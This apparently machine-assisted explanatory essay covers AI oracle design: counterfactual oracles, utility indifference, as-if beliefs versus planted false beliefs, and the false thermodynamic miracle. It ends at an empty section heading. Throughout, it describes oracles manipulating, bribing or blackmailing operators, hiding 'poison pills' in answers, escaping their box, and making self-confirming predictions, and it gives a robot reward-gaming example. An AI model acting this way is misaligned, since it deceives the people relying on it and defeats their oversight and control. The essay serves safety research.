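# Acting as if a belief were true without holding it: a method for designing AI oracles

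## Oracles and the influence of an answer that is read

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. A person types in a question, and the system returns text or a number. It has no other way to affect the world, such as a robot arm, a bank account or a link to other computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about such systems has taken place.

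In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended a standard precaution for oracles. The designer should make the oracle choose its answer as if nobody would read it, even though the oracle knows that somebody almost certainly will. Armstrong insisted that this does not fool the oracle, because its picture of the world stays accurate and the designer changes only what it values.

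### Why build a machine that only answers

One concern is that an AI far more capable than people could have goals that differ from theirs. Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that confining such a system to a text channel closes off physical routes of escape, since a machine without access to factories cannot build its way out. He argued that it also makes the designer's task shorter to state. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts freely in the world, but all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle: it stays in its box and answers accurately. Because those two requirements take much less describing than human values, Armstrong judged a safe oracle to be easier by many orders of magnitude, though he added that readers need not take the estimate too literally.

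Not everyone accepted the shortcut. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 taxonomy of oracles separated systems with goals of their own from calculators that only turn inputs into outputs. An oracle with goals still affects the world through what it tells people, so on this view it is safe only if its goals fit human goals. Its designers would then need the full description of human values after all, and might as well build a benevolent AI that acts freely. The disagreement depends on whether the oracle has anything to gain from its effect on its readers. If it does, requiring it only to stay in its box and answer accurately is too weak, but Armstrong's shortcut still works if a designer can remove that gain.

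### What a perfect box leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an AI in a box that never leaks can still affect the world through its answers. For example, if someone asks for the design of a new machine, the oracle might supply one that works well but contains a hidden component that serves the oracle's ends. Armstrong called such things "poison pills". An oracle might also bribe, blackmail or flatter its operators, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off.

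Some evidence that text alone can do this comes from a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI in a box. He argued with volunteers who played the gatekeeper and stood to receive $10 if they kept him in, and he persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. Five informal games with small stakes are not enough to estimate how often a real system would succeed. But they count against the idea that a forewarned person can always resist persuasion, and Yudkowsky had only human abilities.

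Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* contains an early argument that a system that answers questions might try to escape its box. Correct beliefs are a tiny fraction of all the beliefs a system could form, so a system that reliably finds them must be selecting for them, and selecting for something amounts to having a goal. More computing power would help with that goal, so an oracle might find that the surest way to answer a hard question is to turn everything outside the box into computing hardware. The argument is weak where it moves from selecting correct answers to pursuing them by any means. A pocket calculator selects the correct sum and has no use for more hardware. The argument needs a further premise, that the system picks its outputs by looking at what they will bring about, which is true of only some designs.

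Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case and asked what would still be safe, without trying to settle which designs are dangerous. In their model, the oracle sits in a starting state and chooses one output from a list. Most outputs lead to an ordinary end, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually gets the oracle released, which carries the highest reward available. A reward-maximising oracle therefore chooses *e* whatever the question. They defend this deliberately harsh assumption on the grounds that a design that holds up against an arbitrarily capable oracle should also hold up against a weaker one.

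A prediction can also be self-confirming, meaning that it comes true, wholly or partly, because people read it. This can happen even if the oracle has no desire to escape. For example, if an oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may read the prediction and buy, which makes the share rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave a numerical example. A company will make a profit of 6 if the oracle publishes no prediction. If the oracle does publish one, customers and investors react, and the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the prediction makes it wrong. To be right after publication, the oracle would have to predict 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

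So the question "what will the profit be?" has two defensible answers, 6 if nobody reads the answer and 10.5 if everybody does. In this example only one figure comes true when published. Where readers react more strongly, several different answers can each come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it is sound leaves it standing. Armstrong and O'Rourke regarded questions of this kind as the worst to put to an oracle whose answers people see, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. Rewarding accuracy does not help, since either forecast about the bank is accurate once published. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy has an incentive to predict whichever outcome its readers will bring about most dependably, even though they may dislike that outcome.

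Limiting the length of an oracle's answers reduces manipulation but doesn't prevent it. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs far longer to persuade anyone. It can still steer people through the content of its replies. For example, answering "yes" to "will this bank fail?" is enough to start a bank run.

### How a maximiser weighs its answers

Most of the work on this subject treats the oracle as an expected-utility maximiser. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. The agent is seldom sure which outcome an action will produce, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest sum.

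Take an oracle that can give an honest answer or a manipulative one. The honest answer is worth 1 to it whether or not anyone reads it. The manipulative answer is worth 10 if someone reads it, because it then works, and 0 if nobody does. The oracle thinks it 90% likely that someone will read:

- manipulative answer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- honest answer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

The oracle manipulates, because the honest answer scores higher only when the probability of a reader is below one in ten. At a probability of zero, the honest answer scores 1 and the manipulative answer scores 0.

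The figure of 90% is the oracle's prior, its probability before it takes in a piece of evidence. Now it learns that the office is dark. Suppose the office is dark on 10% of the occasions when someone is going to read the answer, and on 90% of the occasions when nobody is. The conditional probability of one thing given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the thing given. "Dark, with a reader" has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "dark, without a reader" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the office is dark with probability 0.18 in all:

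- probability of a reader, given a dark office: 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

This 50% is the oracle's posterior, its probability after the evidence. The manipulative answer is now worth 5 and the honest one is still worth 1, so the oracle's behaviour does not change. But the example shows that a designer could intervene in either the column of probabilities or the column of utilities.

### An answer written for nobody

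Both problems require a reader, since manipulation needs someone to manipulate and a prediction cannot confirm itself if nobody hears it. The goal is therefore an oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. The oracle in the example would then answer honestly, and the oracle in the company story would say 6. This leaves open whether 6 is useful to people who are about to experience 7.8.

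The simplest way to make an oracle act as if its answer will never be read is to never read its answer. The oracle then has nothing to gain by manipulation, but it is also useless to its owners. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered the closely related plan of always switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer. They found that this would also be safe but useless, because an oracle that can never be rewarded has no more reason to answer well than badly.

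A designer could instead read the answers and give the oracle the false belief that nobody will. The designer would set the probability of a reader to zero in the oracle's model of the world, and the oracle would reason from that badly wrong number. In the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post in which Armstrong presented an early form of his method, one commenter described assigning probability zero to every possible world in which the unwanted event happens, then scaling up the remaining probabilities until they again add up to one. The reply was that this would produce the right behaviour "at the cost of making the AI believe impossible things". Once somebody had read its answer, the oracle would discover that something it held to be impossible had happened, and what it would do next is hard to predict.

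The remaining option is to change the utilities and leave the probabilities alone. The designer gives every outcome in which someone reads the answer the same utility, say 0, whichever answer the oracle gave. The manipulative answer now has an expected utility of 0 and the honest one 0.1, so the oracle answers honestly, though it still estimates a 90% chance that someone will read the answer. Anyone who watched only its choices might conclude that it expected no reader. That expectation is an as-if belief, meaning one that would explain an agent's choices but is not part of the agent's model of the world.

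### Where the idea came from

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with the example of an AI of uncertain loyalty and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would target the detonator first. Armstrong's remedy, called utility indifference, was to adjust the AI's utility function so that it gained nothing by making a particular random event, such as the result of a quantum measurement, more or less likely. The designers then wire the explosives to that event. The AI has no reason to spend effort on the wiring, and the designers don't need to understand the rest of its goals.

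The application to oracles appears in the same LessWrong discussion, in the reply to the commenter who wanted to edit the probabilities. The proposal was to send the oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone looks, and to make the oracle indifferent to whether its answers get through. Armstrong returned to the idea in *The germ of an idea*, where he wondered whether indifference could stop an AI from adapting to any countermeasure at all. He remarked that indifference is often equivalent to an incorrect belief "but less fragile than that". A reader answered that Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, had suggested something similar two years earlier, so the credit is probably not Armstrong's alone.

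In *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous. In his 2015 posts, Armstrong recommended using the trick with the erased answers by default in any oracle whose design allows it. Two years later, he and O'Rourke developed it into the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when its answer is erased.

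Enthusiasm for oracles has been modest since. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) thought the approach "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short time at best, though still worth studying given the stakes. Some people still propose AI that does not act. The posts listed under the wiki's entry on oracles include two from February 2025 in favour of a "static" AI, but they scored only one and two points with the forum's readers, and a forum's index is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Commercial developers have instead built systems that act, and by 2025 these could click, type and search on a user's own computer.

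## What a false belief does to an agent that reasons

An agent with a false belief has a badly wrong probability in its model of the world and reasons from it. When an agent only acts as if a belief were true, the belief matches its choices but isn't in its model, so an observer who sees only the choices may be unable to tell whether the agent holds the belief.

Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, describes two people who make the same choice for different reasons. Sully and Mack follow the Boston Red Sox, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Each is offered one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that the second bet can't do worse, and picks it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004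 is very likely, and picks the same bet on the balance of probabilities. Weatherson treats a belief as an input to deliberation, so on his account the two men differ even though they choose the same bet. He grants that a perfectly rational thinker's inputs can often be inferred from their choices. Some critics of Armstrong's method argue that the difference disappears for an ideal maximiser.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that comes close to having an as-if belief. Its many specific strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, but it contains no rule to do so, nor anything from which such a rule quickly follows. Philosophers who think a belief is just a pattern of actual and potential behaviour could count this as a belief, while those who think a belief must be stored somewhere need not. The definitions used here follow the second view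 because a designer can edit an oracle's probabilities and utilities separately, and the two edits have different side effects.

### Believing something and accepting it for a purpose

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between belief and acceptance in people. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines accepting a proposition as having a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one feels it to be true. *Trust and the doxastic family* (Engel, 2012) calls it the standard example when a lawyer believes her client is guilty but accepts in court that he is innocent. She asks what an innocent man would have been doing that night, looks for a witness who saw him doing it, and tells the jury that the police have the wrong man. Outside the case, she still acts on her belief that he is guilty, and would not lend him her car.

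In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston lists six tendencies of someone who believes a proposition: to affirm it when asked, to feel that it is so, to believe what seems to follow from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised on learning that it is false, and to act in ways that would make sense if it were true. He finds that acceptance largely shares all of these except the feeling. He adds that people can choose what to accept but cannot believe something just by deciding to. Alston may slightly overstate how much acceptance resembles belief, since the lawyer would hardly be surprised if her client confessed.

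Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that a person can reasonably accept something in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, a man deciding whether he can afford to do a building project all at once assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range. He would reason differently if he were offered a bet on the actual total.

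Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, doubts that such cases require a separate attitude. The man believes that top prices are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to explain his caution. Engel also resists a sharp division and treats acceptance as one kind of belief, though he admits that much of the literature has been about terminology. Whether or not Paglieri is right about human psychology, his argument fits an oracle with altered utilities well, because the oracle's probabilities and values already explain its choices.

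The lawyer is therefore only a partial model for an as-if belief. She reasons from the premise that her client is innocent and has to keep her conclusions out of the rest of her life. The oracle with altered utilities still calculates with a 90% chance that somebody will read its answer, and never reasons from the premise that nobody will. An oracle with a false belief is worse off than the lawyer because it has no true belief to fall back on.

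### Why zero differs from one in a million

An agent takes in evidence by multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling. If the prior is zero, the product is zero, however strong the evidence.

A tiny prior behaves quite differently. Suppose an agent thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance of having happened, and then meets independent pieces of evidence, each 100 times likelier if the event happened than if it did not. Each piece multiplies the odds by 100:

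| Pieces of evidence | Starting from one in a million | Starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 0% |

Four good witnesses are enough to change the first agent's mind, but even a million would not change the second's. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning a probability of zero only to statements that are logically false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

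An agent that breaks the rule must still update on the evidence. If any other hypothesis gives that evidence even a tiny probability, the rescaling shifts the probability to that hypothesis. If no hypothesis does, the agent has to divide zero by zero, and the formula gives no answer.

### The agent that cannot believe Kennedy was shot

Armstrong considered an agent that assigns zero probability to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy in Dallas in 1963. Before the shooting, the agent is reckless. If it ran the president's security, it would send the Secret Service home, because it is certain that no assassination can happen. Immediately afterwards, it rejects all evidence of the assassination. It concludes that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded, and the body is that of a twin or an actor. It even suspects that the conspiracy theories about who killed Kennedy are decoys,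 because in all of them he was killed.

Over time, the agent's expectations start to become accurate again. It tries to expose the conspiracy, fails every time, and stops waiting for someone to confess. It comes to expect the next document to point to an assassination too, because conspirators who have faked everything so well will presumably keep doing so.

If the agent investigates thoroughly, it may find even the conspiracy hard to believe. Armstrong's alternative is a miracle in which Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and the president's head exploded at that moment from unrelated natural causes. Some invented numbers show how such an absurd explanation can become the likelier one. Suppose the agent initially gives a conspiracy a probability of one in a thousand and the miracle one in a trillion. A conspiracy has a one-in-ten chance of escaping detection in each serious investigation,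 while the miracle leaves nothing to detect. The conspiracy starts out a billion times likelier, but nine fruitless investigations make the two equally likely, and after twelve the miracle is a thousand times likelier.

An agent that believes in one miracle might expect others. It looks for them, finds none, and concludes that the miracle was unrepeatable and left no physical trace. Its predictions about the future are then almost the same as everyone else's. It would still deny that Oswald killed the president, but hardly any future observation depends on whether he did.

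This is discouraging for a designer who wants to control an agent with a planted falsehood. One wrong number about Dallas led the agent to wrong beliefs about films, witnesses and a corpse, none of which the designer had altered. Once the agent had seen enough evidence, the falsehood stopped affecting its behaviour, although the agent still believed it. How long this takes depends on how much evidence the agent meets and how hard it searches, so the designer would struggle to tell which stage the agent had reached.

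### Changing one probability by hand

The spread of a falsehood does not require an agent that invents conspiracies. It follows from the arithmetic of probability, as the oracle in the office shows. Before it learned whether the office was dark, its full set of probabilities was:

| | Reader | No reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dark office | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lit office | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Now the designer sets the probability of a reader to 0 and changes nothing else. The oracle still gives "a dark office and a reader" a probability of 0.09, which is impossible because two things cannot happen together more often than either one happens.

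The contradiction would also cost the oracle money. One common measure of a degree of belief is the price a person would put on a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. By this measure, the oracle would pay 9 cents for a ticket on "a dark office and a reader" and issue a ticket on "a reader" for nothing. Whenever the first ticket pays the oracle $1, it must pay $1 on the second, so it can never win back the 9 cents.

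The designer can restore consistency by deleting the "reader" column and scaling up the two remaining entries. They add up to 0.10, so the designer multiplies each by ten, which gives 0.9 for a dark office and 0.1 for a lit one. The oracle now expects a dark office 90% of the time, when the true figure is 18%. If it finds the lights on five evenings in a row, the chance of that under its model is one in 100,000, so it has good reason to suspect that the wiring is faulty.

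Suppose the designer insists on keeping the figure of 18%. The probabilities have to satisfy this equation:

P(dark) = P(dark | reader) × P(reader) + P(dark | no reader) × P(no reader)

Setting the probability of a reader to zero makes the first product zero, so the chance of a dark office given no reader has to fall from 90% to 18% to keep the overall chance correct. The oracle is then right about how often the office is dark but wrong about why. The designer can choose which other probabilities to distort, but at least one of them has to be wrong.

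Armstrong's standard for an acceptable edit is that a planted belief that nobody will read the answer should leave the oracle's probabilities for earlier events roughly unchanged and alter only those for later events. Deleting the column fails this test because the lights go off before anyone would have read the answer. His remedy is a scrambling point, a random step that cuts the link between what came before and whether anyone reads the answer. Even with this step, the oracle believes something impossible once a person has read the answer, so Armstrong suggested resetting it.

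### An oracle that believes its actions have no effect

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposed using a deep error in an oracle's model. The error comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI finds its best action by calculating ahead, step by step, to a fixed horizon, but it does not model itself. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its head "just to see what happens", because it cannot represent the possibility that an outside event could change its computation. Even with a sensor pointed at its memory, according to *The Problem with AIXI*, the agent could predict the sensor's readings and still be sure that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories.

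Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and adjust its rewards, for example by lowering them as it starts to lift the anvil. This would change AIXI's incentives without changing its beliefs. The anvil argument may also be overstated. It gives a reason not to rely on AIXI to protect its hardware, but it doesn't prove that AIXI will destroy it.

For an agent that acts in the world, this blind spot is a serious defect. SilentCal suggested that it could keep an oracle in its box. The designer would make the oracle certain that it is epiphenomenal, meaning that none of its actions can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. The oracle would still write correct answers, because it values them for their own sake.

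Suppose this oracle needs a long calculation and, through some route other than its answers, accidentally takes over computers around the world, which do the work and send back the result. The oracle cannot conclude that it caused this. SilentCal expected it to settle on the nearest available explanation, that the world contains a physical AI exactly like itself. The oracle could work out how that AI might escape but would still think the same steps futile for itself.

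The imaginary twin lets the oracle predict events correctly despite a belief it cannot revise, as the conspiracy did for the Kennedy agent. Whether the oracle also behaves normally depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers what its choice is evidence for, it may reason that its twin will do whatever it does, take the steps that would free the twin, and so free itself. If it considers only what its choice causes, it has no reason to spend computing time on an escape it believes cannot work. SilentCal relied on the second kind of reasoning and said this was probably where the proposal needed more work.

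Even if the proposal works, it does not make the answers safe. SilentCal expected the oracle and its supposed twin to settle on the prediction that would be most accurate once published, so self-confirming predictions would remain and the proposal would need a second safeguard for the answers. Armstrong's design rewards the oracle only when its answer is erased. According to SilentCal, this controls which answer the oracle wants to give but does not limit how the oracle finds it.

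Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that an AI with a built-in flaw in its understanding could be even more dangerous if it escaped. SilentCal replied that an escaped AI with a sound understanding would already be as bad as possible. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought that limits on computing power might give every reasoning system some flaws, so designers would have to choose which ones. He also compared the oracle to people, who seem naturally inclined to think the mind is separate from the body. The comparison supports the idea that a reasoner can start out with such a belief, but Sotala noted that some people reason their way past it.

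SilentCal was more worried that the flaw would correct itself. The oracle might build a helper program that tries things at random and repeats whatever works. Such a program keeps the actions that are followed by success, so it needs no belief about whether its actions have effects. An oracle that learned this way could not have the flaw, so the proposal suits only designs that reason explicitly with probabilities, as AIXI does. SilentCal suspected that this dependence on the details of the AI was why Armstrong had come to work with the utility function instead.

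## Making an agent act on a belief it does not hold

Changing an agent's utilities can have the same effect on its choices as changing its probabilities. The LessWrong post *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of Bart, an investor who buys bonds rather than stocks. He may do so because he dislikes losses more than other investors do or because he thinks losses are more likely than they do.

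Suppose a stock will gain $30 or lose $20 with equal probability, and a bond leaves Bart where he started. An investor who counts every dollar the same buys the stock, because 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. Bart could turn it down for either of two reasons:

- he counts each lost dollar twice: 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 40 = −5
- he thinks a loss is twice as likely as a gain: 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 20 = −3.33

The first result is 1.5 times the second, and the same ratio holds for any other pair of gains and losses at even odds, so the two versions of Bart always make the same choice. According to the same post, professional traders use this equivalence to make the mathematics easier, often modelling financial products as if losses were more likely than they are.

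Armstrong makes the same exchange on purpose. To make an agent act as if some event X were more likely than it is, the designer changes how much the agent values things in the worlds where X happens. The method assumes that the agent cannot influence X. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call such an event "unriggable", meaning that whatever the agent has seen and done so far, the probability of X is the same under every policy it could follow from then on. A later section deals with agents that can influence X.

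### Doubling the odds or doubling the stakes

Armstrong gave the general derivation in *Utility vs Probability*. An agent is choosing between two actions, *a* and *b*. Let D(X) be the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* in the worlds where X happens, and D(not-X) the same difference in the worlds where it does not. The agent's overall expected gain from choosing *a* over *b* is then:

gain = P(X) × D(X) + P(not-X) × D(not-X)

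The agent chooses *a* if the gain is positive and *b* if it is negative. The formula can use a single P(X) for both actions only because neither action changes the probability of X.

Now suppose the designer doubles the odds of X, meaning the ratio of P(X) to P(not-X). The two probabilities still have to add up to one, so the designer divides by N = 2P(X) + P(not-X):

gain with doubled odds = [2P(X) × D(X) + P(not-X) × D(not-X)] / N

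Alternatively, the designer can leave the probabilities alone and double every utility in the X-worlds. D(X) then becomes 2D(X):

gain with doubled utilities = P(X) × 2D(X) + P(not-X) × D(not-X)

The two results differ only by the factor N, which is positive and doesn't depend on the actions. They therefore always have the same sign, and the agent ranks its actions the same way in both cases. This method, called utility scaling, works for any positive factor. Halving the utilities in the not-X worlds has the same effect as doubling them in the X-worlds.

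The method also works with more than two actions, because the designer changes the utility of each outcome according to whether X happened, regardless of which action the agent took. If the agent has fifty actions, the same rule changes every comparison between them.

The zero point of the utility scale doesn't affect the choice either, again provided that the agent cannot influence X. Doubling utilities of 1 and 0 gives 2 and 0, while doubling 101 and 100 gives 202 and 200. The difference is 2 in both cases, and only differences affect the choice.

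The designer can make this change without knowing the agent's probabilities, because multiplying the utilities in the X-worlds by ten makes the agent act as if the odds of X were ten times higher than it believes. This is useful if the agent knows more than its designer.

### An oracle that expects a reader

Take the earlier oracle again, with a plain answer worth 1 in every case and a manipulative one worth 10 if someone reads it and 0 if nobody does. This time its answers have a 1% chance of erasure before anyone reads them. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser manipulates:

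- manipulative answer: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- plain answer: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1

The plain answer is better by 1 if the erasure happens and worse by 9 if somebody reads it, so the gain from answering plainly is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 9 = −8.9. The designer can raise this figure by multiplying either the odds of erasure or the utilities in the erasure worlds:

| Factor | Gain from answering plainly, odds multiplied | Gain from answering plainly, utilities multiplied |
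|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.90 | −8.90 |
| 2 | −8.80 | −8.89 |
| 100 | −3.97 | −7.91 |
| 891 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 91.09 |

The gains soon differ in size, but both columns change sign at a factor of 891, where the oracle acts as if erasure were 90% likely. The oracle manipulates below that factor and answers plainly above it.

### Removing the stakes when someone reads the answer

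A designer who has to find the right factor needs to know how much the oracle could gain by manipulation. If a cleverer manipulation were worth 1,000 instead of 10, a factor of 891 would be far too small. The designer can avoid this problem by making the utility the same constant, C, in every world where X does not happen. The expected utility of an action A is then:

P(not-X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A)

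Here u(X, A) is the utility of taking action A in a world where X happens. The first term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. The second term multiplies every u(X, A) by the same P(X), which cannot change their order. The agent therefore picks the action that is best if X happens, whether P(X) is 90% or one in a billion. This fails only if P(X) is exactly zero, because every action then scores the same.

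With C = 0, the modified oracle compares:

- plain answer: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01
- manipulative answer: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0

It answers plainly. An agent that was certain of erasure would score the answers at 1 and 0 and make the same choice.

C can be high, but it must be the same whatever the agent does. If C is 7, the plain answer scores 6.94 and the manipulative one 6.93. If the manipulative answer were worth even 0.02 more than the plain one when somebody read it, its score would rise by 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. That is more than the 0.01 that the plain answer gains from the erasure worlds, so the oracle would manipulate again. An exact maximiser acts on a one-in-a-billion event as readily as on a 1% event, but the rarer X is, the smaller the error in the utility function that would make the method fail.

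### The same result for a whole plan of action

An agent that acts over a long period chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each thing it might observe. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the constant-utility method works for policies too, and call the result "effective disbelief".

Suppose Z is an unriggable event that the designer wants the agent to treat as impossible. An agent that really disbelieved in Z would delete every possible history in which Z happens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Let V be the value of a policy to that agent. An agent that keeps its true probabilities, but receives a constant reward *c* whenever Z happens, gives the same policy this value:

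P(Z) × *c* + P(not-Z) × V

No policy changes P(Z) or P(not-Z), so any policy that maximizes V also maximizes this sum. The result holds from any point in the agent's history where not-Z is still possible.

They illustrate the method with a coin toss. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails accepts a bet on tails at any odds, even if it has to risk a fortune to win a cent. Another agent thinks heads is quite possible, but its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads. It accepts the same bet because losing would not lower its reward.

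The longer example is a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people who seem to be 18 or over, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance suggests the right age group two times out of three. The robot can ask for proof of age, but it loses 1 point each time it does. A person checks a random 1% of visitors and corrects any wrong wristband, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. The robot earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without.

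The robot soon gives everybody a wristband, because more wristbands mean more drinks to serve. This earns it 0.99 points per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult.

The designers now make the reward count only when the person checks the visitor's age, and set it to zero the other 99% of the time. In the worlds that still count, the person corrects every mistake, so only adults reach the bar with a wristband. Extra wristbands no longer bring extra drinks. The average scores in those worlds are:

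- wristbands for everyone: 1/2 for drinks − 1/2 for corrections = 0
- wristbands for people who look adult: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
- proof of age from everyone: 1/2 − 1 = −1/2

The robot gives wristbands to those who look adult, although it knows that nobody will check most of them. The method has removed its reason to cheat but has not made it better at telling adults from minors. About one visitor in six is still a minor who gets a drink, down from nearly one in two before the change.

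### The false thermodynamic miracle

Armstrong worked out the constant-utility case before he gave the general rule for scaling. In March 2015 he posed it as the puzzle of how to build an AI that acts as if some event were almost certain, when its designers correctly think the event is almost impossible. The AI is much cleverer than they are, knows everything they know, and must react sensibly when the event does not happen.

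Armstrong's solution uses a signal travelling along a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always arrives intact, but in extremely rare cases the gas molecules happen to move together in a way that replaces it with a random one. Armstrong called this a thermodynamic miracle. He assumed that the AI could neither cause such a miracle nor make one more likely. The designers give the AI a constant utility in every world where no miracle replaces the signal.

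A second AI at the far end of the wire turns on only if it receives a particular 100-bit "ON" code, and it erases itself if it receives anything else. The designers send the ON code.

The first AI expects the code to arrive and the second AI to turn on. But the first AI's actions affect its utility only if a miracle replaces the code with 100 random binary digits, and the chance that these match the ON code is 2^−100, or about 1 in 10^30. It therefore acts as if the second AI will almost certainly stay off.

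Then the code arrives intact, as expected. The only worlds that still matter to the first AI are those in which a miracle erased the ON code and, by pure chance, replaced it with an identical one. The first AI now acts as if this had happened, and so as if the second AI were on. The designers know that the original signal got through without a miracle, which is why Armstrong called the miracle false.

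The first AI knew in advance that it would almost certainly have to change course. It still has no reason to hold back. If ε is the probability of a miracle, there are three possibilities:

| What happens in the wire | Probability | Can the first AI affect its utility? | Does it change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ON code gets through | 1 − ε | No | Yes |
| A miracle writes a different code | ε × (1 − 2^−100) | Yes | No |
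| A miracle writes the ON code again | ε × 2^−100 | Yes | Yes |

In nearly all the worlds where the agent changes course, its utility is constant, so the wasted effort does not lower it. The agent almost never changes course in worlds where its actions affect its utility.

For example, suppose the first AI can spend a day preparing to do a job alone. The preparation is worth 1 to it if the second AI stays off and −1,000 if the second AI turns on. An ordinary AI would expect to lose almost 1,000, so it would not prepare. The modified AI counts only the miracle worlds, where preparing gains 1 almost every time and loses 1,000 about once in 10^30. It therefore prepares, even though it is almost certain that it will drop the plan the next day.

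The designers could also give the AI a milder as-if belief by using a shorter code. If the random digits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, a ten-digit code makes the AI act as if the second AI had a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning on. Armstrong thought a designer could change what was at the far end of the wire to make an AI act as if it believed almost anything.

He also warned that in most of the worlds that matter to the first AI, the designers have sent the right code and the second AI has failed to turn on. The designers would probably be baffled and start to investigate. The first AI plans for designers in that situation, so the real designers need to work out beforehand how they would react if it happened.

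The very long code creates a further problem if the first AI's instruments can be wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they report the ON code when a different code has arrived. Among the miracle worlds, a false report is about 10^21 times more likely than a miracle that happens to produce the ON code. After seeing the ON code, the first AI would therefore act as if its instruments were faulty and the second AI were still off. It would resemble the agent that refused to believe Kennedy was shot, except that its model of the world stays accurate. A ten-digit code avoids the problem, because a 1 in 1,024 coincidence is far more likely than the false report.

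### A version without the wire

Armstrong also described a purely computational way to get the result, based on a puzzle that another forum member had posted. In the original puzzle, a reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million, and lets it take one. Omega has already simulated an agent of the same kind and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if several tied. The agent's best strategy is to choose at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. A different kind of agent can work out that random choice makes all the boxes tie, so the money is in box 1, and take that box.

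In Armstrong's version, Omega runs the AI to find the probability it gives each of the 2^100 possible codes, then sends the code with the lowest probability, or the first in order if there is a tie. If the AI gives any code a higher probability than the rest, Omega will not send it. The AI therefore seems forced to give all the codes the same probability, and Omega then sends a row of 100 zeros. Observers know this in advance, but the AI cannot give that code a probability above 2^−100.

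Armstrong said this achieved the same outcome, but he trusted it less than the wire. He thought it would be easier to define a miracle at a particular place and time than to be sure the AI would never find a way around the restrictions on its computation. He also doubted the setup would remain stable and well defined. If the AI did not spread its probability perfectly evenly, nobody could be certain which code Omega would send.

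The wire example is also preferable because its first AI correctly predicts that the ON code will arrive, but disregards the prediction because of its utilities. In the computational version, the AI assigns a badly wrong probability to the row of zeros. That is a false belief by the definitions used here, although the AI cannot correct it without changing which code Omega sends.

### When a change in utility can replace a change in belief

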